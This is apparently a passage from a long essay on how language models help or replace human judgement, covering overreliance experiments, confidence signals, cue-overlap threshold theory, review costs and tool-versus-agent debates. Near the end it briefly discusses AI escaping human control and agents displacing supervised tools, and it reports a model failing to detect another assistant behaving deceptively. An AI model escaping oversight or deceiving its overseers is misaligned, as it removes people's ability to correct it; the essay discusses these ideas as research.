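The formula's result depends heavily on *d*, and several experiments suggest how large it might be. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), 46 people answered questions with help from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which supplied its two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. The analysis covered 122 questions from the set on which the model was least confident. Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference, but not much.

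The wrong suggestions did less damage than those figures imply. When the model was right, its help raised participants' accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 24.6%, against 19.3% for people without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The questions were hard, and most people would have got them wrong anyway. Accepting a wrong answer lowers accuracy only if the person would otherwise have found the right one. This did happen in the wider set of 191 low-confidence questions. On 15 of them, most people without help were right, but most of those who saw the model's wrong suggestions were not.

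This experiment doesn't give a direct estimate of *d*, because the table describes someone who can do the task herself. When the model was wrong, participants who rejected its suggestions were right only 29% of the time. Participants ended up with a wrong suggestion in about 48% of these cases, which would put them near the bottom row of the table. That figure excludes the roughly 22% of adopted answers that were correct, presumably because people had chosen the model's second suggestion. The participants were also members of the public, working on the questions that gave the model the most trouble, so an expert reviewing work in her own field might do much better.

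In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the problem more directly. They showed people a model's answer and explanation and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. They then compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants never saw this confidence. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

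People were less well calibrated than the models. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap, and on the multiple-choice questions it arose mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. People were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, a difference called the discrimination gap. Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the confidence of people who read the models' explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. So the models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the reader.

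Longer explanations also made people more confident in the model's answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants who could choose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions went with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, their answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. These participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge, and overruling the model more often would probably have made them less accurate.

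People also differ in how they work with a model. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which researchers planted plausible misinformation in a model's answers and measured how much of it got into people's finished work. Participants had a search engine on the same screen. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the 77 participants answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who relied on the model least read the task carefully first, then looked closely at particular details. Those who relied on it most tended to skip that first reading and copy whole paragraphs, and some accepted misinformation after hesitating over it. The study can't show whether careful habits prevented the errors or more capable people simply had better habits,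 but *d* evidently varies a good deal between users of the same model.

### Better confidence signals

One reply is that a model should tell people when to doubt it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much this could help. They showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. After answering, participants saw an AI system's answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100, could change their own answer, and then learned the correct one. Each participant did this 100 times.

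For four of the groups, the AI was right 66% of the time, and only the quality of its confidence scores varied. A fifth group had a less accurate AI with excellent confidence scores. Li and Steyvers derived a formula for the accuracy of an ideal user, who takes the AI's answer whenever its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than she is. The last column below applies their formula to someone who is right 55% of the time without the AI, the average in the experiment.

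| AI accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People alone | People with the AI | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

(People can slightly beat the "ideal" figure because the formula gives everyone the same 55% chance on every trial, while real people vary and find some trials easier than others.)

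Better confidence scores raised accuracy by as much as 11 percentage points without any improvement in the AI's answers. An AI that was right only 55% of the time, but whose scores almost always showed when it was wrong, was as useful as the best of the systems that were right 66% of the time and more useful than the other three. This is a serious problem for any view that sets the augmentation threshold at a single level of accuracy. People also used the scores fairly well, although they saw a number instead of a paragraph and were given the right answer after every trial, conditions that chatbot users rarely have.

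Existing language models can't yet provide signals that good. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed earlier studies and found that the AUC of models' confidence usually fell between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, going from useless confidence scores to scores with an AUC of 0.76 made a difference of only about two percentage points. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence had an AUC of about 0.8 on their low-confidence questions, but about 0.5 when it judged whether another AI assistant was behaving deceptively. They tried 19 ways of measuring its confidence on those tasks, and none was meaningfully better than chance.

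A model could also withhold answers when its confidence is low, but users would lose many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

They propose that models should give doubtful answers but word them as doubtful. They argue that we trust doctors, who don't know everything, because doctors distinguish a diagnosis from a hypothesis. Under their proposal, a model should sound uncertain when it would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. This seems achievable, since it depends only on the model's own behaviour, but it can't expose an error that the model makes every time. If a model misreads 20 contracts the same way on every run, it will sound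 confident about all of them.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of such wording by having the models begin their explanations by saying they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", then looking only at cases where the wording matched the model's real confidence. Both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap narrowed. But people's final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because people who knew an answer was doubtful still didn't know the right one. In the dot experiment, people alone were right more than twice as often as chance, so they could use their own judgment when an answer was doubtful. A confidence signal is most useful to someone who can do part of the task herself or look up the answer when the model is unsure.

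Reading the signal also takes attention. Wickens and Colcombe tested an alert with a middle level for aircraft that would pass close to the boundary of a conflict, and found no overall benefit over a simple alarm. In their first experiment, pilots responded faster with the three-level alert when the joystick task was easy but slower when it was hard. If the same is true of language models, hedged answers will help least when people are busiest, which is also when they rely on the model most.

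### Sources, contradictions and answering first

A model can also give people an explanation or sources to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult objective questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers using real systems, to control whether each was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

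Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. In the formula, sources raise *d*, while explanations lower it but also lead people to reject fewer right answers. Explanations could therefore help when the model is usually right and little is at stake, but do harm when a missed error would be serious. The benefit of sources depends on whether people open them and whether they are reliable. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which people rarely clicked on sources, and others in which AI systems supplied inaccurate or invented ones.

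People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Developers would normally try to remove such contradictions, but if a model's explanations became more coherent without its answers becoming more accurate, readers would lose one of the few clues that an answer is wrong.

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, report that prompts like this, which they call cognitive forcing functions, can reduce overreliance. But answering first is clearly not enough. Everyone in the study by Jones and colleagues answered the questions and rated their confidence before the conversations began, and without feedback the always-wrong model still persuaded them about half the time. Li and Steyvers's participants also answered first, so neither experiment shows how people would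 have done if they had seen the AI's answer first.

Answering first may also defeat the purpose of using the model. If the professional in the GDPval example had to finish her own version before opening the model's, she would spend 404 minutes on the task and another 109 on review. She might produce better work, but she wouldn't save time. The method makes more sense for short judgements, such as whether a clause is enforceable, or when a rough first answer is enough for her to notice a disagreement.

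Xu and colleagues tried a different division of work, in which the model broke each question into smaller ones and participants answered those on which it was least confident. Participants no longer gained only when the model was right, but that was because they made no significant gain whether it was right or wrong. Simple warnings may not do much either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists a randomised trial that, according to its title, found that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail.

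Feedback had the largest effect on reliance in these experiments. In the study by Jones and colleagues, it cut the always-wrong model's success from 48% to 21% and raised the always-right model's from 38% to 67%. It therefore also corrected underreliance, which appears in ChatBench, a collection of conversations between people and models, as well. An employer can't give immediate feedback on questions whose answers nobody knows, but it could mix in questions it has already answered. It is less clear how much people would learn about a model that is sometimes right. In the first experiment with feedback, the half-right model's persuasiveness did not differ significantly from that of the always-right or always-wrong model, although people's confidence shifted further towards the always-right model's answers.

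## The view that helping is a stage on the way to replacing

Feedback and better confidence signals would let people gain more from the models they have, but the models keep improving. On this view, a weak model makes a person's judgement worse, a stronger one improves it, and an even stronger one gives the best results when the person leaves its answers alone. Models would then improve human judgement only within a range of reliability, and the width of that range and how quickly models pass through it would matter more than where it starts.

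Amin and colleagues derived this sequence mathematically in February 2026. The same six researchers, with Kong as first author, then adapted the theory to yes-or-no decisions and tested it on data. Replacement also follows from a simpler argument based on the cost of review.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Both papers treat evidence as a collection of cues. A cue is any piece of information that bears on the answer, such as a phrase in a contract, a test result, or a pattern remembered from earlier cases. If the model has ten cues and the person has nine of them, the overlap is 90%.

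People often treat two sources as independent when both relied on the same facts, a mistake called correlation neglect.

A medical example from Amin and colleagues shows how much it can matter whether a physician and a model rely on the same evidence. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and the physician and the model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them has looked at a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it after looking at separate evidence, the chance is 83%. But if the model read the same scan as the physician and repeated her conclusion, the chance would still be 6.5%, though a physician who neglected the overlap would believe it was 83%.

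Amin and colleagues prove that, under common ways of scoring decisions, the benefit of a model's help equals the value of the new information it provides minus the loss from mistakes people make in using it. Help does harm when the loss exceeds the value.

Suppose a physician has 20 equally informative cues about whether a patient has an infection, and is right 76% of the time. A language model has ten cues, nine of which she also has, and is right 69% of the time. If she adds the model's evidence to her own, she counts nine cues twice. The one new cue doesn't make up for the double counting, so her accuracy falls to 75.3%. If she could see which cues the model had used and counted each one once, her accuracy would rise to 76.6%.

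### The two thresholds

Kong and colleagues measure the strength of someone's evidence by a quantity called capability (τ), which is the number of cues multiplied by how informative each one is. Cues are noisy, so any one of them may point the wrong way, but they favour the truth on average. Someone with capability τ who goes by the balance of her cues is right with probability

Φ(√(τ/2))

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is less than *x*. A capability of 1 gives an accuracy of 76%, 2 gives 84%, and 4 gives 92%.

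How well the person does with the model depends on three more quantities: the overlap (λ), her trust (β), which is the weight she puts on the model's evidence, and the model's capability divided by hers (*t*). A trust of 1 means that she takes the model's evidence at face value. If she neglects overlap completely, she adds β times the model's evidence to her own. It follows from the paper's formulas that she and the model then do as well as a single decision-maker whose capability is

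(1 + β*t*)² / (1 + β(β + 2λ)*t*)

times hers. Overlap appears only in the denominator, so more of it always makes the pair less accurate.

The pair beats the person when this expression is greater than 1. That happens when *t* is above the augmentation threshold:

(β + 2λ − 2) / β

If this is zero or less, any informative model helps her. The pair beats the model when the expression is greater than *t*, which happens when *t* is below the replacement threshold:

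(2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

Both formulas assume that yes and no are equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence. For a person who is right 76% of the time, trusts the model fully and neglects overlap, they give these results:

| Overlap | Model harms her if its accuracy is below | Model does better alone if its accuracy is above | Accuracy of the pair if the model is also right 76% of the time |
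|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never harms | never | 84.1% |
| 30% | never harms | 86.2% | 81.0% |
| 50% | never harms | 81.6% | 79.3% |
| 70% | 67.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| 90% | 73.6% | 76.8% | 76.6% |
| 100% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

At 90% overlap, the pair is the best choice only while the model's accuracy is between 73.6% and 76.8%. A model that improved by four percentage points could go from making her less accurate to outperforming the pair on its own. At 30% overlap, the model helps from the start, and the pair remains the best choice until the model is right about 86% of the time.

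Above the replacement threshold, she still does better with the model than without it, but she makes its answers worse. She counts the shared cues twice, so she gives too little weight to the cues only the model has, and a strong model has many of those.

The thresholds rise with the person's own skill. With 50% overlap, a specialist who is right 95% of the time does better working with the model than the model does alone, until the model's accuracy reaches about 98.2%. So even for one task, this theory doesn't give a single level of reliability at which people should leave the work to the model.

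It also predicts very little harm in the first stage. At 90% overlap, the model that most harms the person who is right 76% of the time is itself right about 65% of the time, and it lowers her accuracy by only about 0.9 percentage points. Even at 100% overlap, she loses at most about 1.3 points. The lawyer who tossed a coin whenever she disagreed with a 60% accurate model lost five points. If weak models do serious harm, double counting is probably not the main reason, unless people also trust the models too much.

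Some distrust protects a person from a weak model's errors, but it also reduces how much she benefits from a strong model. If she gives the model half the weight it deserves, the augmentation threshold at 90% overlap falls from 73.6% to 70.8%, and the replacement threshold at 50% overlap falls from 81.6% to 80.0%. If she gives it less than half the weight it deserves, the model does better alone once it is reliable enough, even with no overlap.

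The earlier theory, by Amin and colleagues, is less favorable to the pair. It covers estimates of a quantity, such as a price, scored by squared error. Any informative model still helps if the overlap is below 50%, but the range in which the pair is best disappears before the overlap reaches 100%. If the person's own evidence is as informative as what everyone knew beforehand, the range disappears at 75% overlap, and above that the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the model alone. Double counting makes people overconfident, which pulls a numerical estimate too far from what was likely at the start. In a yes-or-no decision with even odds, overconfidence alone doesn't change the answer. But Kong and colleagues find that the range also disappears before 100% overlap for yes-or-no decisions when one answer is likelier at the start.

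Amin and colleagues call replacement inevitable if models keep improving and people don't get better at using them. Their conclusion depends on the overlap between a person's cues and a model's staying about the same as models improve. They argue that it will if each new model draws more cues at random from the same pool, because the model picks up cues familiar and unfamiliar to the person in constant proportions. For example, a person who has half of the pool would have about half of the cues of any model, weak or strong.

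### The test on ChatBench

To test the theory, Kong and colleagues used data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). Online workers had answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral judgement, first alone and then while chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from Meta. They could ask the model whatever they liked, and earned a flat $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. The full set of 396 questions comes from MMLU, a widely used test of language models.

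Kong and colleagues kept the cases in which the worker answered alone and the model then recommended a definite answer. This left 2,199 answers from 315 workers. Workers were right 61% of the time alone and 82% of the time with a model.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Answers analysed | 1,160 | 1,039 |
| Model's recommendation right | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Worker's final answer right | 85.1% | 79.5% |
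| Model wrong, worker's final answer right | 51 | 74 |
| Model right, worker's final answer wrong | 89 | 66 |

With GPT-4o, workers lost more right answers than they gained, so the model would have done better alone. With Llama, the small difference in the workers' favour could easily be due to chance. So the stronger model was past the replacement threshold and the weaker one was close to it, as the theory predicts.

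The last two rows also suggest a simpler reason for replacement, which doesn't depend on cues or overlap. Workers ended up with the right answer in 38% of the about 135 cases where GPT-4o was wrong, and in 33% of the about 221 cases where Llama was wrong. They ended up with a wrong answer in about 9% of the cases where GPT-4o was right and 8% of the cases where Llama was. Workers treated the two models very similarly, but GPT-4o gave them fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that they could replace with wrong ones.

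If a person corrects a share *r* of the model's mistakes and spoils a share *s* of its right answers, the model does better alone once its accuracy is above

*r* / (*r* + *s*)

With both models pooled, *r* is about 35% and *s* about 8.4%, which puts the replacement threshold for these workers at about 81%. The workers corrected the models' mistakes at roughly four times the rate at which they spoiled right answers. For them to improve on a model that was right 97% of the time, that ratio would have had to exceed 32. This may be the strongest argument for the third view, because it applies whatever the reason for people's errors. But as models improve, *r* may fall because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot, and *s* may fall because people defer more to a model they know is very accurate.

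The test provides little evidence about harm, because in the theory a model can harm a person only if it is less accurate than she is, and both models were more accurate than the workers. It also provides little evidence that double counting is the explanation. When Kong and colleagues estimated overlap directly, by checking whether the same questions were hard for workers and models, they got only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Across both models, overlap was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and zero in moral judgement. When they inferred overlap from how workers used the models, they got 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama, so GPT-4o now had the higher estimate. They also rejected the assumption that workers neglected overlap completely, but couldn't determine how well workers allowed for it.

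Distrust seems to have lowered the workers' accuracy more than double counting did. Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the models' evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they went with its answer about 70% of the time. A simulated rule chose between the two answers using the worker's stated confidence and the model's record on that question, and it picked GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time. This rule raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, which is still slightly below the accuracy of the model alone.

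The comparison is somewhat unfair to the workers. The model's record came from up to 50 attempts at each question, but a worker saw only one conversation and couldn't know how the other attempts had gone. Some of their apparent distrust may therefore be a lack of information. For Llama, the same simulated rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers. They could read the model's reasoning, which the rule couldn't use, and this apparently helped them more than knowing its record would have.

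Both models date from 2024, and the questions were multiple choice, with known right answers and little at stake. GPT-4o's successors are probably further past the threshold on questions like these, but specialists working in their own field would have a higher threshold than these workers.

The workers also asked the questions, a contribution that accuracy figures for the model alone can hide. When Chang and colleagues gave the models the full question and all the possible answers, GPT-4o beat Llama by an average of 25 percentage points. When workers did the asking, the difference was nine points if they went straight to the model and five if they answered alone first. Workers sometimes left out part of the question, and sometimes noticed a mistake in the model's reasoning, which they had more opportunities to do with Llama. An employer who compares a model's test score with what staff achieve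 by chatting to it may overestimate the benefit of removing the staff, unless something else can give the model the whole problem.

### When checking stops paying

The other argument for replacement concedes that people catch errors and asks whether catching them is worth the time. In the extended GDPval formula, a professional spends *R* minutes reviewing each output. She catches a share *d* of the bad ones and redoes those tasks in *H* minutes each, while each one she misses costs *L*. If she accepts every output unread, she spends no time on review and never redoes the task, but every bad output costs *L*. Her expected cost is then (1 − *w*)*L*, where *w* is the chance that the output is good enough. Setting this below the cost with review, and rearranging, shows that dropping review pays when

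1 − *w* < *R* / (*d*(*L* − *H*))

Each review costs *R* and saves *L* − *H* when she catches a bad output, because she redoes the task instead of suffering the consequences. As the model improves, she catches fewer bad outputs per hour of review, until reviewing costs more than it saves.

With GDPval's averages of 109 minutes for *R* and 404 for *H*, and a reviewer who catches 80% of bad outputs, the thresholds are:

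| Cost of a missed error | Using the model with review beats working alone above | Dropping review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 2*H* | 39% | 66% |
| 10*H* | 74% | 96% |
| 100*H* | 96% | 99.7% |

Higher stakes raise both thresholds. A model just reliable enough to use unchecked when a missed error costs 10*H* is about reliable enough to start using, with checking, when a missed error costs 100*H*. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its GDPval comparisons. At that rate, it would be reliable enough to use unchecked if a missed error cost 2*H*, but too unreliable to use at all if a missed error cost 10*H*.

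Higher stakes delay replacement but do little to lengthen the period in which people and models should work together. That period lasts while the model's failure rate falls from 26% to 3.7% if a missed error costs 10*H*, and from 3.5% to 0.34% if it costs 100*H*. Each drop is about three halvings, so if failure rates halved at a steady pace, the period would be about as long in both cases.

A better reviewer makes more difference. With the higher stakes, a reviewer who caught 95% of bad outputs without taking longer over each one would be worth keeping for more than five halvings. If review took half as long and caught as many errors, then at 10*H* the model would become worth using at 69% instead of 74%, and review would remain worthwhile until 98% instead of 96%. Tools that make checking easier would therefore make models useful sooner and delay the point at which they replace people.

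Having a poor reviewer check the model's work may never be worthwhile. If a missed error costs 10*H* and she catches less than about 30% of bad outputs, the two thresholds meet at a reliability of 90%. She should then do the task herself unless the model's reliability is above 90%, in which case she should let it work unchecked. Amin and colleagues also found a direct switch from person to model when overlap was high, but there the cause was that the person misused the model's output.

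Replacement that has already happened in part of a job may not show up in a model's average accuracy. Suppose that a model gets 94% of a professional's tasks right, and the loss from a missed error is 10*H*. By the table, she should review everything. But if the model gets 98% of the routine tasks right, which are four-fifths of the total, and 78% of the rest, she should review only the rest. The better she can tell the two kinds of task apart, the sooner most of her reviewing will stop being worthwhile.

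Review also shows whether the model is still reliable, an important benefit that the formula leaves out. A professional who stopped checking at 97% reliability might not notice if her tasks changed and it fell to 90%. She could guard against this by reviewing a random sample of the outputs. Reviewing one in 20 would take about five minutes per task on average, so this benefit is a good reason to check some outputs but not all of them.

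### Whether people can put it off

Replacement in the cue theory results entirely from human error. A person who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse after seeing the model's evidence, since she could ignore it whenever it was useless. She would also never do worse than the model alone, since she could ignore her own evidence. Amin and colleagues conclude that teaching people to allow for overlap between the model's evidence and their own, or designing displays that separate new information from what they already know, would let a person with the model outperform the model alone for longer.

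This reply is correct, but it may not matter much once the model is strong. If the person who is right 76% of the time works with a model at the replacement threshold of 81.6%, with 50% overlap, and she neglects the overlap, the pair also scores 81.6%. If she weighed the model's overall verdict against her own perfectly, the pair would score 82.0%. An employer would be unlikely to pay a salary for those 0.4 percentage points unless mistakes were very expensive. Once the model's accuracy reached 84.1%, she would have nothing to add, because at that overlap the model would have every cue she has.

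Combining evidence correctly also takes knowledge that most people lack. According to *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), earlier work proved that a rule based only on the overall accuracy of the person and the model generally can't make the pair better than both. Like the lawyer with her 38 disagreements, a person needs some idea of when the model goes wrong. This may help explain the results of *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis covering 1,955 comparisons. People with AI did better than people alone, but in the subset that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI.

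People may be able to learn to work better with AI, as the title of *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* suggests. There is some evidence that working with AI is a skill of its own. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study by Riedl and Weidmann that estimated how well people solved problems alone and with an AI, and found that these were distinct abilities. People who gained more from the AI on questions it could solve also tended to gain more on questions it couldn't, which is hard to explain if they were only copying its answers. If practice improves this skill, the replacement threshold will rise, although models may improve faster than people.

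Developers could also reduce the overlap by training models to predict what people miss instead of what they already know, as Amin and colleagues suggest. The last column of the threshold table shows the possible gain. If the person and the model are each right 76% of the time, reducing the overlap from 90% to 30% raises the pair's accuracy from 76.6% to 81.0%, even though the model is no more accurate. A model built this way might look unimpressive on a standard test, because such tests score the model alone.

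The more important reply is that people have information that models lack. A physician can see how a patient walks into the room, and a lawyer may know from a phone call that her client cares more about speed than price. Amin and colleagues allow for this by dividing cues into those a model can access and those it can't. This limits their claim that replacement is inevitable, because even a better model can't use cues it can't access.

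Suppose that 12 of the physician's 20 cues are also available to the model and the other eight come from examining the patient. The model has access to 24 cues in all, including those 12, so the overlap is 50%. Even if it used all 24, it would be right only 78.1% of the time, which is below the replacement threshold of 81.6%. The physician and the model together would be right 80.1% of the time, even though she still counts the shared cues twice. In this case, the model could not become more accurate alone than with her unless it gained access to new information.

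The model might well gain that access. The physician could type what she saw into the chat, or a hospital could give the model a camera and the patient's full record. Amin and colleagues note that new sensors or new kinds of input would change the overlap. If the model could also reach her remaining eight cues, she would eventually have nothing left to add. How long people stay useful would then depend partly on how much of what they know reaches the model, which can change even if the model's reasoning doesn't improve.

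## The view that design and incentives decide, not reliability

On this view, a model of a given reliability can either help a person or compete with her, depending on what the product is for and the interests of whoever pays for it. How much of a person's knowledge reaches the model also depends on what somebody builds and pays for. A hospital could give its model a camera and every patient's record, or it could spend the same money on a display that shows the physician what she has overlooked.

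The model that is right about 80 of the lawyer's 100 contracts could augment her reasoning or replace it. A law firm could use the same answers to mark clauses she should read again, or to approve contracts automatically and employ fewer lawyers.

### Competing for work and for authority

People and models compete for paid work when an employer or client could buy the same result from either. They compete for authority over a decision when they might disagree and someone has to choose whose judgement to follow. A lawyer whose firm pays her to sign whatever a model recommends keeps her job but loses her authority. If the firm instead dismisses nine of her colleagues and puts her in charge of ten copies of the model, she gains authority and they lose their jobs.

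Replacement, meaning that no person's judgement enters the result, is a loss of authority, so employment figures are poor evidence of it. A lawyer who signs everything would be counted as employed even if the model made all her decisions. If a firm cut nine jobs but a person there still had the final say, the figures would include those nine losses even though the model had not replaced human judgement.

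### The Turing Trap

The best-known argument about paid work is *The Turing Trap*, by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022). It starts from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could imitate a person so well that nobody could tell their answers apart. Many researchers have since made human-like AI their goal. Brynjolfsson expects such AI to bring large benefits, but thinks that researchers, firms and governments favour it too much over technology that helps people do new things.

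The argument begins with bargaining power. If a machine does what a worker already does, her employer can refuse her terms and use the machine. If the machine lets her do something new, it is worth much less without her, so she can insist on a share of the gains. Suppose a client would pay $100 for a model's opinion on a contract and $180 for a joint opinion from the model and a lawyer. Provided no other lawyer would do it for less, she can ask for up to $80. If a better model raises those figures to $170 and $185, the joint opinion is worth more, but she can ask for at most $15.

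Brynjolfsson then argues that, historically, most economically useful knowledge was in people's heads, where nobody else could own it. No single person could know enough to run even a medium-sized business, so knowledge and the power that came with it were spread among many people. Once a firm has put that knowledge into a machine, the firm can own, copy and sell it.

A government could tax the machines' owners and share out the proceeds. But people whose work nobody needed could do little if the owners later wanted to give them less, and the owners could use their wealth to gain political power. The trap is an equilibrium in which people without power cannot improve their position. Brynjolfsson compares this to free trade. Economists proposed compensating the people who lost from it, but the winners gained power and didn't keep the bargain.

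Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more wealth than automation. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their existing work, they would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but their health and living standards would still have been far worse than ours. Most of the value people have created since then has come from new goods and services. He cites Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller for the figure that 60% of people work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Productivity gains also don't have to reduce employment. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but demand for flights grew so much that the number of pilots rose.

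Brynjolfsson argues that firms choose imitation even when augmentation would be worth more, because imitation is easier to plan and measure. Researchers who copy a human skill already know that the task is possible and useful. A manager can put a machine into one step of a process, compare the results with the old ones, and cut labour costs, usually the largest item in the budget. Redesigning the whole process is harder but can be worth much more. Amazon, for example, changed how people find and buy books, while robot cashiers would have saved ordinary bookshops only a little money.

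Taxes favour automation too. In 2021, the top US federal tax rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, and a business with no employees paid no payroll taxes. Firms also have too little reason to train people, since a trained worker can take her skills to a competitor. Brynjolfsson wants governments to correct these incentives without slowing the technology down. According to *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025), the economists Acemoglu and Johnson also think society can and should steer AI. One of the paper's examples is using tax breaks or research funding to encourage tools that help teachers tailor their lessons rather than tools that replace them.

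The argument about bargaining power is persuasive, but reliability still matters. The lawyer's maximum fee fell from $80 to $15 because the model got better, and nobody had to design it to compete with her. Brynjolfsson also relies partly on how hard it is to automate a whole job. In a 2018 study of 950 occupations, he and two colleagues found none in which machine learning could do every task. That finding describes what machines could do at the time, so it becomes less reassuring as they improve.

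It can also be hard to say whether a technology helps workers or replaces them. A bulldozer makes its driver more productive but puts people with shovels out of work. Brynjolfsson acknowledges this, and it is one reason he prefers broad incentives to rules about particular technologies.

### Tools and agents

An older dispute, about authority, began with people who worried that a very capable AI might escape human control. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky criticised a charity that worked on this danger for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the available data, but a tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver can choose another. Karnofsky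 argued that programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so even an extremely capable AI could run as a tool, and would be much safer that way.

Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that security measures should stop them from launching unsafe agents. But he also suggested that programmers could gradually give a tool more freedom to collect data, removing particular human reviews once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. For those steps, his proposal has the same outcome as the third view, because people are removed once the tool performs well.

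In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents, partly because customers want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to reach her destination. People also slow the process down. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, faster software can't more than double the system's speed. As the software gets faster, removing the supervisor brings a larger speedup, and a firm may eventually prefer an AI that is worse in many respects but cheaper or quicker. If so, competition could lead firms to replace people before the model alone is as accurate as the person using it.

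Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. Gwern says that from around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people contributed little beyond preparing openings.

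Agents may also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and how much computation to spend on a problem. Similarly, researchers who analyse a trial's results as they arrive can often stop with a fraction of the sample that a fixed trial would need. Gwern argues that an agent should never do worse than a tool, provided it can learn when not to act, because it can also act as a tool and only answer questions. Law and fear of rare disasters could slow adoption, but Gwern expects the pressure to use agents to remain.

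However, plenty of software has stayed passive. A spreadsheet does nothing until someone enters data, and agents haven't driven it out of the market. Gwern's argument is strongest where speed is valuable and the customer can specify the result in advance, as in trading or chess. It is weaker where people work out what they want by looking at the options, as Engelbart's architect did.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that advanced AI will be a single mind with goals. He expects a growing collection of services that each perform a task. Research and development also consists of tasks, so developers can automate more and more of it. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he describes this automation leading to a system that can develop a service for any task, where an agent would be one of many products.

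Drexler's model avoids giving general authority to one system, but it would not necessarily keep people in charge of particular decisions. He expects that AI services could eventually automate human tasks very thoroughly. Even a program that only scores insurance claims from 0 to 1 replaces human judgement on some claims if the insurer automatically pays every claim that scores above 0.9.

*Cyborgism*, a 2023 essay by Nicholas Kees and a writer known as Janus, proposes speeding up AI safety research by having people steer a language model closely instead of handing projects to an autonomous one. In an interface called Loom, the model writes several continuations of a text, shown as branches of a tree, and the person chooses which to develop. The model can be quite unreliable, since a bad branch is easy to abandon. But the method only helps if the person chooses well. Her role would shrink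 if a model learned to choose as well as she does, and a record of her choices would be good material for training such a model.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a different design, Scientist AI, that would explain and predict without having goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Scientists could use it to generate hypotheses and plan experiments, and developers could use it to block dangerous actions by AI agents. To keep its predictions from influencing the events they describe, users could ask what would happen if the system had no effect on the world.

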